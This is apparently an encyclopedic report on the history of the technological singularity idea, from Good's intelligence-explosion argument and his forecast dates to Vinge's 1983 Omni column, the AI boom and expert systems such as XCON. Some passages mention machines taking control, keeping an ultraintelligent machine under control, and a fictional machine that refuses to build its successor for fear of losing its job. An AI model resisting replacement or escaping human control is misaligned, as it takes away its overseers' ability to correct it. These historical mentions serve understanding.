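# The technological singularity: its origins in the 1980s and the record of its forecasts

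## What the terms mean, and the idea before 1980

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than human comes into existence and people can no longer predict what follows. In most versions, engineers build an artificial intelligence (AI) about as capable as a person, then a better one, which helps to design its own successor, and progress speeds up until nobody can follow it. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist, named the idea in 1983, but the reasoning is older. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave part of it in 1951, when he wrote that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments. The statistician I. J. Good worked out much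 of the rest between 1959 and 1970, and also predicted when it would happen.

### Five terms and three claims

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) uses *singularity* to mean a limit on foresight, the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The arrival of minds better than ours brings it about. Those minds could be computers, but they might also be a network together with its users, people very closely linked to their machines, or people whom biologists had improved.

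*Intelligence explosion* is Good's term for a process in which machines that surpass people at design produce better machines, which produce still better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. The idea overlaps with Vinge's singularity, but there could be a singularity in his sense without an explosion if somebody built one superhuman machine and all further improvement then stalled. Many writers ignore the difference. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, use both names for a single chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

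An *ultraintelligent machine*, a term also coined by Good, far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. *Human-level AI* is a weaker notion, a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Forecasters differ on what "roughly" covers, and many disputes over who predicted what result from that difference.

*Strong AI* has two senses. The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind and doesn't merely behave as if it did. In later popular use, it means AI as generally capable as a person. A machine that could do all the work of a lawyer or a chemist without having a mind would be strong AI in the popular sense but not in Searle's. The people who forecast such machines before 1980 mostly cared about capability. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962)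 approves of how Turing avoided metaphysics by defining thinking as the ability to answer questions, over a teleprinter, in a manner resembling a human being. To the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain would have no motives, Good replies that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel pain after all.

Arguments about the singularity also tend to run together three claims that need separate evidence: that human-level machines are possible, that they are near, and that once they exist they would set off a runaway. This report calls these claims possibility, nearness and runaway. Someone can believe in the runaway while thinking human-level machines are five centuries off, or expect the machines in twenty years without expecting a runaway. A missed date is evidence against nearness but has little bearing on the other two claims.

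### Von Neumann's remark

The word *singularity* had appeared in connection with technological progress by 1958. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who did fundamental work on quantum theory, game theory and computing, died in February 1957, and his friend Stanisław Ulam wrote a long memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society. In that memoir, *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about how technology and people's way of life were changing faster and faster. The changes seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

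This sentence is Ulam's paraphrase of one conversation among many, though later writers often treat it as a quotation from von Neumann. Just before it, Ulam describes a different worry of von Neumann's, that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft of the memoir in haste to meet a deadline, though he still had time to make changes. The exact wording is therefore weak evidence of what von Neumann said.

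They are suggestive words all the same. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so erratically that it approaches no limit, finite or infinite. One sentence can't settle whether either man meant the term strictly. But on the next page Ulam writes that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", which is the mathematician's technique for extending a function beyond the region where it first had a definition. No such extension can give the function a value at an essential singularity. If the two images belong together, and that is a guess, the remark means that extrapolation from the past fails at some point ahead, which is close to what Vinge later meant by unpredictability. (Ulam adds a detail for collectors of forecasts. Von Neumann mostly guessed right about the events leading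 to the Second World War, then thought another calamity extremely likely almost at once, and was wrong.)

Ulam's sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines, however. Vinge noted in 1993 that von Neumann uses the word "singularity" but appears to have ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect, which Vinge considers essential. Without it, Vinge thinks, we would get a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb. Von Neumann described a horizon but no particular machine beyond it, so his remark gives little support for possibility, nearness or runaway.

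### Good's argument

Good (1965) begins *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by stating that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Most of the paper is about memory, meaning and networks of artificial neurons, and the argument that made it famous, set out below, takes up a few lines.

1. People can build a machine with ordinary human intellectual abilities.
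2. If they can do that, then for perhaps double the cost they can build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities.
3. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
4. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
5. Those machines could do the same in their turn, and the gains would not peter out.
6. Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

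Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument depends on premise 3, which counts machine design as an intellectual activity. The premise looks like a truism, and that is why the argument can be so short. Good defines the machine as better than everyone at every intellectual activity, so once machine design counts as one, the machine must be better than everyone at designing machines. A machine that outplayed every grandmaster and outdiagnosed every doctor would be remarkable, but it would not set off an explosion if it designed computers no better than a competent engineer. Good's definition is also stricter than his argument requires. A machine with no gift for poetry or politics would be enough if it were good enough at designing machines.

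Design may not be purely intellectual. Good himself expects engineers to find the right parameters for his machine by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment, and experiments on physical equipment take time. A cleverer designer would presumably need fewer of them, but how many fewer is an empirical question that no definition of ultraintelligence can answer.

Good leaves premise 5 unstated, and it is not trivial. Suppose each machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as that predecessor improved on the one before. The gains then add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds twice the first gain, however many generations go by. Every machine designs a better one, as the argument requires, but the improvement still levels off. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good wonders whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might run into problems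 of organisation it couldn't overcome and become "mentally unbalanced", as businesses and countries can grow too large. He prefers other explanations of why people are no cleverer than they are, and calls it "odds on" that machines face no such ceiling, though he doesn't offer much of an argument for those odds.

In Premise 2, Good answers a remark that annoyed him. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good thought this showed that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He grants that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but thinks it "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. He gives no calculation for the factor of two. He also discusses a science-fiction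 story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He suggests that the machine could instead improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment. Later writers call this recursive self-improvement.

Vinge judged that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. This is a fair criticism of the 1965 paper, which discusses danger only briefly and half playfully. In it, Good values an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the estimated worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but adds that the value could be positive or negative. The criticism is less fair to a lecture he gave at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). There he says that an explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination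 of the human race, depending on how the machines handle matters, and that the important thing will be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

### Good's moving dates

In the same lecture, Good gave an early estimate of when a useful artificial brain might be built. He was discussing the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's artificial neural network, and asking how much money artificial brains deserved. He guessed that a "really useful" one would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range from 1972 to 1988 counting from the lecture. The guess was conditional on someone building one within the next 100 years, and Good said only that he thought this more likely than not. He saw the number of neurons in the human cortex as a reason to doubt a quick success. In favour of one, he expected electronic units to run perhaps a million times as fast as neurons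 within ten years, and he thought deliberate selection would work better than natural evolution, which is wasteful and blind.

Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be of much use until it came close to a critical size, so there would be only a short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many extremely good ones. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

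By 1962 Good had narrowed his forecast to a single year, 1978. The route in his essay starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could probably build a machine with a baby's latent intelligence, and a further small percentage would reach that of the baby Newton. This machine would then be educated, taught how it works, and asked to design a larger and far more economical machine, at which stage science would advance faster than it ever has. Good guessed, for what it was worth, that all this would happen in 1978 at a cost of 10 to the power 8.7 dollars, give or take one in the exponent. That is about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. The year matches the middle of his earlier estimate (December 1958 plus 20 years), so he had mostly just dropped the range.

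Good also wrote that his expectations might be wrong, and that people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and similar tasks. Such machines would still translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. If machines could do no better than that, he looked instead to breeding human geniuses for an explosive development of the sciences.

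Good was vaguer about the date in his 1965 paper, which he had drafted in 1963. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) expected one within a few decades and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reports that the date in that article was about 1994, plus or minus 10 years.

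| Published | What Good expected | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain, if anyone builds one within a century | 1972 to 1988 | 13 to 30 |
| 1962 | A machine that designs its successors, and explosive progress in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | By 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | 14 to 34 |

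The rows are not strictly comparable, since a useful artificial brain is less advanced than an ultraintelligent machine, though Good's view about critical size implies that the two are close. Between 1962 and 1970 his central date moved sixteen years later, but he kept his whole argument for the runaway.

### Simon, Minsky and the article in *Life*

People writing AI programs made forecasts too. Muehlhauser, who tracked down many of the originals for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that some of the most famous look different in context. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of the field, said in a 1957 talk that there were already machines that think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He didn't say how many years that would take, but he predicted in the same talk that within ten years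 a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.

Simon's best-known line is from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be able within twenty years to do "any work that a man can do". The surrounding passage is about employment, and Simon argues from comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party does the work in which its relative lead is greatest or its relative lag smallest. People would therefore keep jobs that require flexibility in rough surroundings, jobs that involve some kinds of problem solving, and service jobs where face-to-face contact is essential. Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't so clear Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI.

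That seems half right. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs even if machines could do everything, so it doesn't weaken Simon's claim about machines, which he labels as technological. But in context, the claim contains no hint of a runaway. Simon expected that by about 1980 there would be capable machines, and that people would spend somewhat less time on an organisation's daily work and somewhat more on maintaining the system that did it.

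Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made more open-ended forecasts. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, which would mean the 1990s.

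Part of this confidence came from chess. As Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck later described them, the first AI researchers believed that anyone who understood the essence of great chess would understand the core of human intellect, even though many brilliant people were mediocre players. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal, which seemed plausible then, of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. But some people were more cautious. In 1960, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. Until then, he expected people and computers to work in close partnership. He allowed 15 years for using that partnership, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

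Probably nobody made the most extreme forecast of the era, which *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970. It appeared in an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. According to Darrach, Minsky said "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in "three to eight years". The machine would then educate itself with fantastic speed, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. A mass-market magazine had thus printed all three claims: possibility, nearness and runaway. Darrach added that other researchers found the timetable a bit wishful and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark.

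Minsky denied it vehemently at the time, wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 still called the quotation "made up". He had an obvious motive to deny it, and a denial decades later is easy to make. But other evidence supports him. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen. The article misspells the robot's name and calls Turing "Ronald". It describes Shakey as able to roam the moon for months without instructions, though, as the historian Daniel Crevier wrote, the robot could barely negotiate straight corridors. Given these problems, the quotation can't count as evidence of what Minsky expected, let alone what the field expected.

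### A survey, and second thoughts

A 1972 survey gives better evidence of what the field expected. The British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level, and published the results in 1973. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). The median respondent expected such systems between 1992 and 2022. Roughly three in four thought they would take more than 20 years, so the *Life* timetable and the "give us 15 years" of its anonymous experts were minority views.

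The survey was small, and Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005. The respondents apparently did not say how confident they were, so guesses and firm convictions count equally. Still, they were close to the work, and they were much more cautious than the few founders who are usually quoted.

People were growing cautious partly because of the programs themselves. The showpiece of the early 1970s was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis at MIT. It answered typed English questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks, resolved ambiguous pronouns, and could explain its own actions. The historian Thomas Haigh describes it in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column for Communications of the ACM. Programs of that time searched through possible sequences of actions, and in any realistic setting the sequences multiply until the computer runs out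 of time and memory. A table of blocks was small enough to keep the search manageable. Researchers hoped the methods would carry over to larger worlds, but they didn't. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably even within its small domain.

Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, found it growing explosively and wondered whether general-purpose intelligence could be far off. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder and the demonstrations had turned out to be only simple ones. In 1977 McCarthy, who had earlier planned on one decade, told a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs: "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He said, "I believe it'll take five to 500 years." With that range, he accepted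 that the goal was possible but did not predict whether it was near. Minsky later claimed to have held a similar view around 1970, although the earliest endorsement that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981.

### Whether the 1970s had an AI winter

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after it fails to meet expectations. Histories usually date the first one to the mid-1970s. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, cut its spending on AI around 1973, and that same year the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report that led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Some accounts start earlier. A 1966 committee found no prospect of general machine translation of scientific text, and the US government cancelled its translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks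 had severe limits, and funding for neural-network research then dwindled to almost nothing.

Haigh says this winter never happened. He accepts that AI had prominent sceptics from the late 1960s onward, but he describes the 1970s as a time of steady growth for the research community and dates the real winter to the end of the 1980s. Some of his evidence comes from teaching. The model computing curriculum of 1968 had only one advanced elective on AI, and its description suggested doubts that the subject was mature. By 1978 AI was becoming a more standard part of a fast-growing degree, and seven AI textbooks had come out between 1971 and 1977. Mentions of artificial intelligence in a large collection of English texts also rose steadily through the decade. Nils Nilsson, who was an AI researcher at the time, goes further and calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", when the promise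 of applications kept up overall funding from government and industry.

Much of the disagreement is about which evidence to look at. British researchers outside the two favoured universities clearly had a winter, and so did people working on neural networks or machine translation. Textbooks and course lists lag behind research funding, so they could keep growing through a few bad years. But a winter for the whole field requires a general fall in both funding and interest. There is little evidence that interest fell, and Nilsson's testimony on overall funding counts against a general fall in funding. On the evidence so far, Haigh has the better case.

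The histories do agree that by the early to middle 1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be and to avoid promising it soon. Money and attention poured into the field in the early 1980s, mostly for expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's hand-written rules to one narrow task). According to Crevier, some older researchers then warned their younger colleagues against overclaiming.

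## Vinge gives the idea its name, 1981 to 1986

Vernor Vinge came to the idea of the singularity through a problem in writing fiction. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University while also writing science fiction. He earned a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, San Diego, published his first story in 1965, and retired from teaching in 2000 to write full-time (*Vernor Vinge*, interview in *Locus*, 2008). He died in March 2024, aged 79.

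### Characters cleverer than their author

It is hard to write a convincing character who is much more intelligent than you are. An author can spend a week on a remark that the character makes in a second, look up facts that the character knows by heart, or decide how a mystery ends and then let the detective deduce it. These tricks can produce a character who thinks faster or knows more than the author, but not ideas that the author was incapable of having, and a mind far more intelligent than a human's would presumably have many of those.

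"Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine Analog in 1966, narrowly avoids this difficulty. According to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, its hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee whom surgery has made as intelligent as a human, and an experiment has given his brain a wireless link to computerised stores of data. Norman is therefore about as bright as a person with a very good library, so a human writer can portray him. The obvious next step is to give the same treatment to a human. John W. Campbell, the editor of Analog, had implied that this would be a problem because a superhuman mind would have motives that people couldn't understand.

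Vinge took that step in the novella "True Names" (1981), which SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* credits with establishing his reputation. A tribute to Vinge on the university radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity points out that the internet then had a couple of hundred host machines, and lists runaway artificial intelligence among the things he imagined in the story. The novella's hackers meet in a shared virtual world, and one of them seeks absolute power over the real one. At the climax, two of the hackers control so much of the world's computing power that they become far more than human. Vinge describes this briefly, mostly as it feels to them, and then returns them to their ordinary abilities.

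Vinge couldn't have kept them at full size for a whole book, and a later interview suggests why. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010), first published in Wired in 1995, he said that people don't have enough depth for 10,000 years of life, which would be like playing a tape loop, so an immortal would have to keep growing. But someone who grew a billion times bigger would resemble the original person about as much as an adult resembles a zygote, and to Vinge that began to sound like death again. Kelly said it sounded more like birth, and asked whether a zygote had died to become him. Vinge compared the self to a thimble of indigo dye tipped into a bathtub. The water is still pretty blue, but after a few million years the self has to expand again. If he is right, starting a character as a human doesn't guarantee that an author can still portray it after it has grown.

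### The page in *Omni*

In 1982 Vinge turned this problem for novelists into a claim about the real future. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes a 2001 interview in which he recalled taking part in a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that if anyone ever achieved human-equivalent intelligence, things would be very different very soon. The creative impetus would no longer come from people, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". He said this was the first time he used the term "technological singularity", and that the panel led to a 900-word piece for Omni, a magazine of popular science and science fiction.

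The piece appeared in January 1983 as that month's "First Word", the magazine's guest opinion column. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." Its central passage is five sentences long and begins, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." The passage offers no evidence that this is possible or that it will happen soon. Vinge leaves the means open, since "intelligences" could be computers or improved living brains like those in his own stories.

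Vinge writes that when people create minds more intelligent than their own, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", a change as "impenetrable" as the tangled space-time in the middle of a black hole, and people will no longer be able to understand the world. Vinge's singularity requires only one step past human intelligence, whereas Good's intelligence explosion requires many.

Vinge ends by saying he believes the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers" because it makes realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He says a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, so that the world is still intelligible when the story begins.

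The step from greater intelligence to an unknowable future is the weakest part of this argument. It has some support, since anyone who could work out every move of a cleverer opponent would have to be as clever as the opponent. But a club chess player playing a grandmaster can still predict who will win. Similarly, people might foresee a good deal about a world with superhuman minds. Those minds would still have to obey the conservation of energy, for example, and if we knew what they wanted, we could expect them mostly to get it.

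Vinge's best reply is that we wouldn't know what greater minds wanted. We can forecast the chess game only because we know the grandmaster is trying to win, and Campbell's point was about motives. In the 1995 interview, Vinge's own comparison was with the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom. No chimpanzee could have predicted even the outcome of that, let alone the steps leading to it. But chimpanzees don't make forecasts, so their failure to foresee us may not tell us much about how well a species that does make them would do. The word "impenetrable" goes further than the defensible claim, which is that a greater mind with unknown aims would make detailed forecasts worthless.

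### What the black hole comparison supports

People who borrow the word *singularity* tend to confuse two properties of a black hole. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the curvature of space-time grows without limit towards the centre of the hole, and at the centre the equations no longer predict anything.

Vinge borrows the second. He explained in 1995 that the idea has this name because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", according to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, a collection of early statements about the internet. Nothing in the central *Omni* passage becomes infinite, and Vinge doesn't mention a curve.

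A graph can rise steeply without having a singularity in the mathematical sense. If computing power doubles every two years, it will be about 10 to the power 15 times greater after a century, but it will still be finite on every date. A quantity can reach infinity at a definite time only if it grows faster than exponentially. For instance, if a quantity *x* grows at a rate equal to its own square, then *x* equals 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the time and *T* is a constant that depends on the starting value, and *x* grows without limit as *t* approaches *T*. Anyone claiming a mathematical singularity has to show that progress follows such a law. Vinge's claim doesn't depend on one, and charts of growing computer speed support it only through what they imply about when a greater-than-human mind might arrive.

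As an image of failed prediction, a black hole's horizon, the surface from which no light escapes, fits Vinge's idea better than its centre does. Relativity breaks down at the centre for everyone who uses it, whereas Vinge's limit depends on who is predicting, since the new minds would presumably understand their own world well enough. Someone outside the horizon can't see past it, but a traveller who falls into a very large black hole needn't notice anything unusual when crossing it. People who lived through the arrival of superhuman intelligence might similarly find that each week followed more or less sensibly from the one before, though nobody could have described the result forty years earlier. Vinge may have been putting the idea more mildly by 2008. Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* summarises an interview from that year in which the future becomes "difficult for us to comprehend",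 although the phrase is Orban's.

### Whether Vinge gave a date

In the *Omni* passage, Vinge wrote "soon" and named no year, so his forecast cannot be checked as Good's failed forecast of 1978 could. He came closest to a date when he advised that a story set more than a century ahead needs a catastrophe, such as nuclear war, to keep its world intelligible. This suggests that he expected the singularity by about 2083 if no catastrophe occurred, but that year is a loose outer limit inferred from a remark about plotting. He published explicit years in his 1993 paper.

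Some people have confused the two publications. *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, a page on the reference site History of Information, dates the *Omni* essay to January 1993, ten years late. Vinge's bibliography and the dictionary both give January 1983, as does Socrates (2012), *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, which includes Josh Calder's scan of the page. The error matters because it moves the naming of the idea from the middle of a boom in commercial AI to the years after the boom had collapsed, and makes the explicit forecast of 1993 look like part of the original claim.

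### *Marooned in Realtime*

Vinge first answered the problem of the unwritable character at length in *The Peace War* (1984) and its sequel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). People in these novels can seal themselves inside "bobbles", impenetrable force fields in which time stands still. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* explains that Vinge gets round the singularity by splitting the world up in time. A character who enters a bobble before the singularity and leaves it afterwards skips the period that no author could write about.

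The people of the second novel come out onto an Earth that is millions of years older. Continents have drifted together, plants and animals have evolved into forms they don't recognise, and every trace of civilisation has worn away. Everyone who was not in a bobble vanished long ago. The novelist Jo Walton, in *Murder in deep time* (2009), describes the book as a mystery in which a detective has to solve a crime from geological ages ago. The larger mystery is where humanity went, and each character has a theory. Vinge raises alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war, and gives a reason to dismiss each. That leaves the possibility that people turned into something that had no further use for the planet.

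The clues come from the last few years before the disappearance. In the early twenty-third century, one group of slightly superhuman people learns to distil antimatter directly from the sun and builds a time machine. Two years later another group, slightly more intelligent still, finds these projects boring. Readers can understand the first group and just about imagine the second, and they can guess that nobody could write about whoever came two years later.

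A disappearance in the twenty-third century is hardly "soon", but the *Omni* essay explains the late date. Vinge's invented history includes a devastating war and then decades under a regime that suppresses technology, which is roughly the delay he had told other writers they would need. The date is therefore a plot device rather than one of his forecasts.

Vinge added an afterword to *Marooned in Realtime* in his own voice. Author Wars' *Afterword (Marooned in Realtime)*, an entry in an online bibliography, lists it as a 1986 essay included in both the first hardcover and the later paperback. Walton, writing for the science-fiction site Reactor, remembers her astonishment at reaching the end of the novel and discovering that Vinge claimed to believe in the coming singularity. She had thought it was a great idea for a story, maybe two or three stories, but "too obviously silly for anyone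 to really believe". She doesn't mention any odds or a year for it.

### Who had heard of it by 1990

Vinge's idea had certainly reached science-fiction readers. Analog serialised both novels, and both were finalists for the Hugo, science fiction's best-known award. In April 1989 the magazine published a story by Marc Stiegler in which one character asks another, "Have you ever heard of Singularity?" and attributes the idea to Vinge by name. But the explanation that follows already leaves out Vinge's main point, the emergence of a mind greater than ours. Stiegler's singularity is a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us, which is closer to what Ulam reported of von Neumann.

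Max More, a philosopher who later helped turn the idea into a movement, was another early reader. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he dates his first reading of *Marooned in Realtime* to May 1989. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has no examples of "singularity" in this sense between January 1983 and Stiegler's story. Volunteers send in its quotations, so it probably missed some uses, but a six-year gap doesn't suggest that the term was widely used.

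Vinge wasn't especially famous even in San Diego, where he taught at the state university. In 1987 the San Diego Reader, a weekly newspaper, ran a long cover story on the city's most successful science fiction and fantasy writers: David Brin, Greg Bear and Raymond Feist. The article doesn't mention Vinge, who had just published his second Hugo finalist in a row. The newspaper chose the writers for their sales (one of Brin's novels had sold nearly 400,000 copies), so Vinge's omission is poor evidence about his influence within the field.

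The same article is better evidence on Vinge's claim that the singularity was haunting other writers. Brin expected a civilisation "almost unrecognizable" within forty years. Bear expected a revolution that no one could conceive, "except science fiction writers, maybe". He meant genetics, with an understanding of the brain to follow, and he also expected people to supplement the way the brain works. Neither complained in the article that the future had become impossible to write about, and Brin had won his Hugo for an interstellar epic set hundreds of years ahead. Two writers are a small sample, but they were Vinge's colleagues and neighbours, and the article gives little sign that the problem haunted them.

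People who worked with computers also knew Vinge, but mostly for his story "True Names" rather than for the singularity. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database says the story made him a cult figure among internet veterans, who valued it for what it foresaw about privacy, anonymity and multiple identities online.

There is little evidence of how AI researchers received Vinge's idea, and most of it concerns Marvin Minsky. Author Wars' *First Word (Omni, Apr 1983)* records that Minsky wrote the "First Word" column in April 1983, three months after Vinge. He also wrote an afterword to a 1984 edition of "True Names". So at least one of the field's founders had read Vinge's fiction closely, and some scientists had heard the argument at the 1982 panel. This is far from enough to show that AI researchers in the 1980s discussed the singularity among themselves, or that it affected what they built or promised.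 Minsky would not have needed Vinge to suggest that machines might overtake people, since he had been saying so publicly since 1961.

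## The AI boom and its collapse, 1980 to 1993

When Vinge's column appeared in January 1983, companies and governments were starting to spend heavily on AI. Most of the excitement was about expert systems, programs designed for narrow tasks, which had little to do with greater-than-human intelligence. The spending lasted for most of the decade, and Haigh considers the slump that followed the first real AI winter.

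### How an expert system works

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had studied under Herbert Simon, did more than anyone to establish the approach. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, traces it to the late 1960s, when Feigenbaum set out to automate the work of scientists and doctors by writing down what they knew. His first system, Dendral, inferred the structure of chemical compounds from their formulas and laboratory measurements. A later one, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections. His group then removed Mycin's medical rules and kept the general reasoning program, which they called Emycin, so that others could add rules for other subjects.

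An expert system therefore has two parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, and the inference engine compares them with the facts of a case and applies the ones that fit. Ordinary programs contain expert knowledge too, but in a less usable form. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, give the example of payroll software, which includes a good deal of tax law but only as instructions for calculating pay. If an employee asks how much tax two more deductions would save, a programmer has to write new code to answer, even though the relevant law is already in the program. Bobrow and his colleagues reserve the term *knowledge-based* for systems that store their knowledge explicitly and can use it with some flexibility.

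A knowledge engineer interviews a specialist, drafts some rules and runs them on test cases. When the system makes a mistake, the engineer traces the chain of rules that led to it and asks the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a highly capable professional.

Here is a toy system that checks orders for an imaginary computer maker. Every disk drive must connect to a controller, which is a circuit board with two ports, and every controller needs a slot in a cabinet.

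1. If a disk drive has no controller and some controller has a free port, connect the drive to that controller.
2. If a disk drive has no controller and no controller has a free port, add a controller to the order.
3. If a controller has no slot and some cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
4. If a controller has no slot and no cabinet has a free slot, add an expansion cabinet to the order.
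5. If every disk drive has a controller and every controller has a slot, print the assembly diagram and stop.

The inference engine checks the rules in order, applies the first one whose conditions hold, and starts again at the top. Suppose a customer orders three disk drives and a main cabinet with one free slot but forgets to order controllers.

| Step | Rule | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
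| 1 | 2 | Adds controller A |
| 2 | 1 | Connects drive 1 to controller A |
| 3 | 1 | Connects drive 2 to controller A, which is now full |
| 4 | 2 | Adds controller B |
| 5 | 1 | Connects drive 3 to controller B |
| 6 | 3 | Puts controller A in the main cabinet |
| 7 | 4 | Adds an expansion cabinet |
| 8 | 3 | Puts controller B in the expansion cabinet |
| 9 | 5 | Prints the diagram and stops |

This sequence follows from the rules and the order, and nobody wrote it down in advance. A different order would produce a different sequence without any change to the program.

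Suppose another customer orders the same equipment plus a tape drive, a new product that needs its own kind of controller. The program goes through the same nine steps and prints the same diagram, because no rule mentions tape drives. The conditions of rule 5 still hold, since they cover only disk drives and controllers. The program gives no error message, and the tape drive arrives without a controller to plug it into.

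The engineer has to ask a specialist what a tape drive needs, write separate versions of rules 1 and 2 for it, and add a condition to rule 5. Simply changing "disk drive" to "drive" throughout would make rule 1 connect the tape drive to the free port on controller B, which is a disk controller. A catch-all rule that alerted a human whenever a part had no connection would have caught the first mistake but missed this second one, because the tape drive would be connected, but to the wrong controller.

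### XCON

The most famous expert system did this job for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold VAX computers. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it and called it R1, while DEC called it XCON. McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that a typical machine had about 90 components, and that the program worked out what to add or substitute to make the order consistent and complete. Technical editors had previously checked the orders by hand. In *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account, Polit recalls that this checking had become a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate it had failed.

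*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how McDermott acquired the system's knowledge. Starting in December 1978, he spent five or six days learning the basics from DEC's people, read two manuals repeatedly, and within four months had a version with fewer than 200 rules about VAX computers. It handled the simplest orders but made many mistakes on the rest. For another four months, experts criticised its output while he corrected the rules at fault or split them in two. By June 1980 the system had 772 rules. Of these, 480 were about configuration, and the others held more general knowledge needed to use them. One rule assigns a disk drive with two ports to two controllers of the right type, provided that neither has any other device yet.

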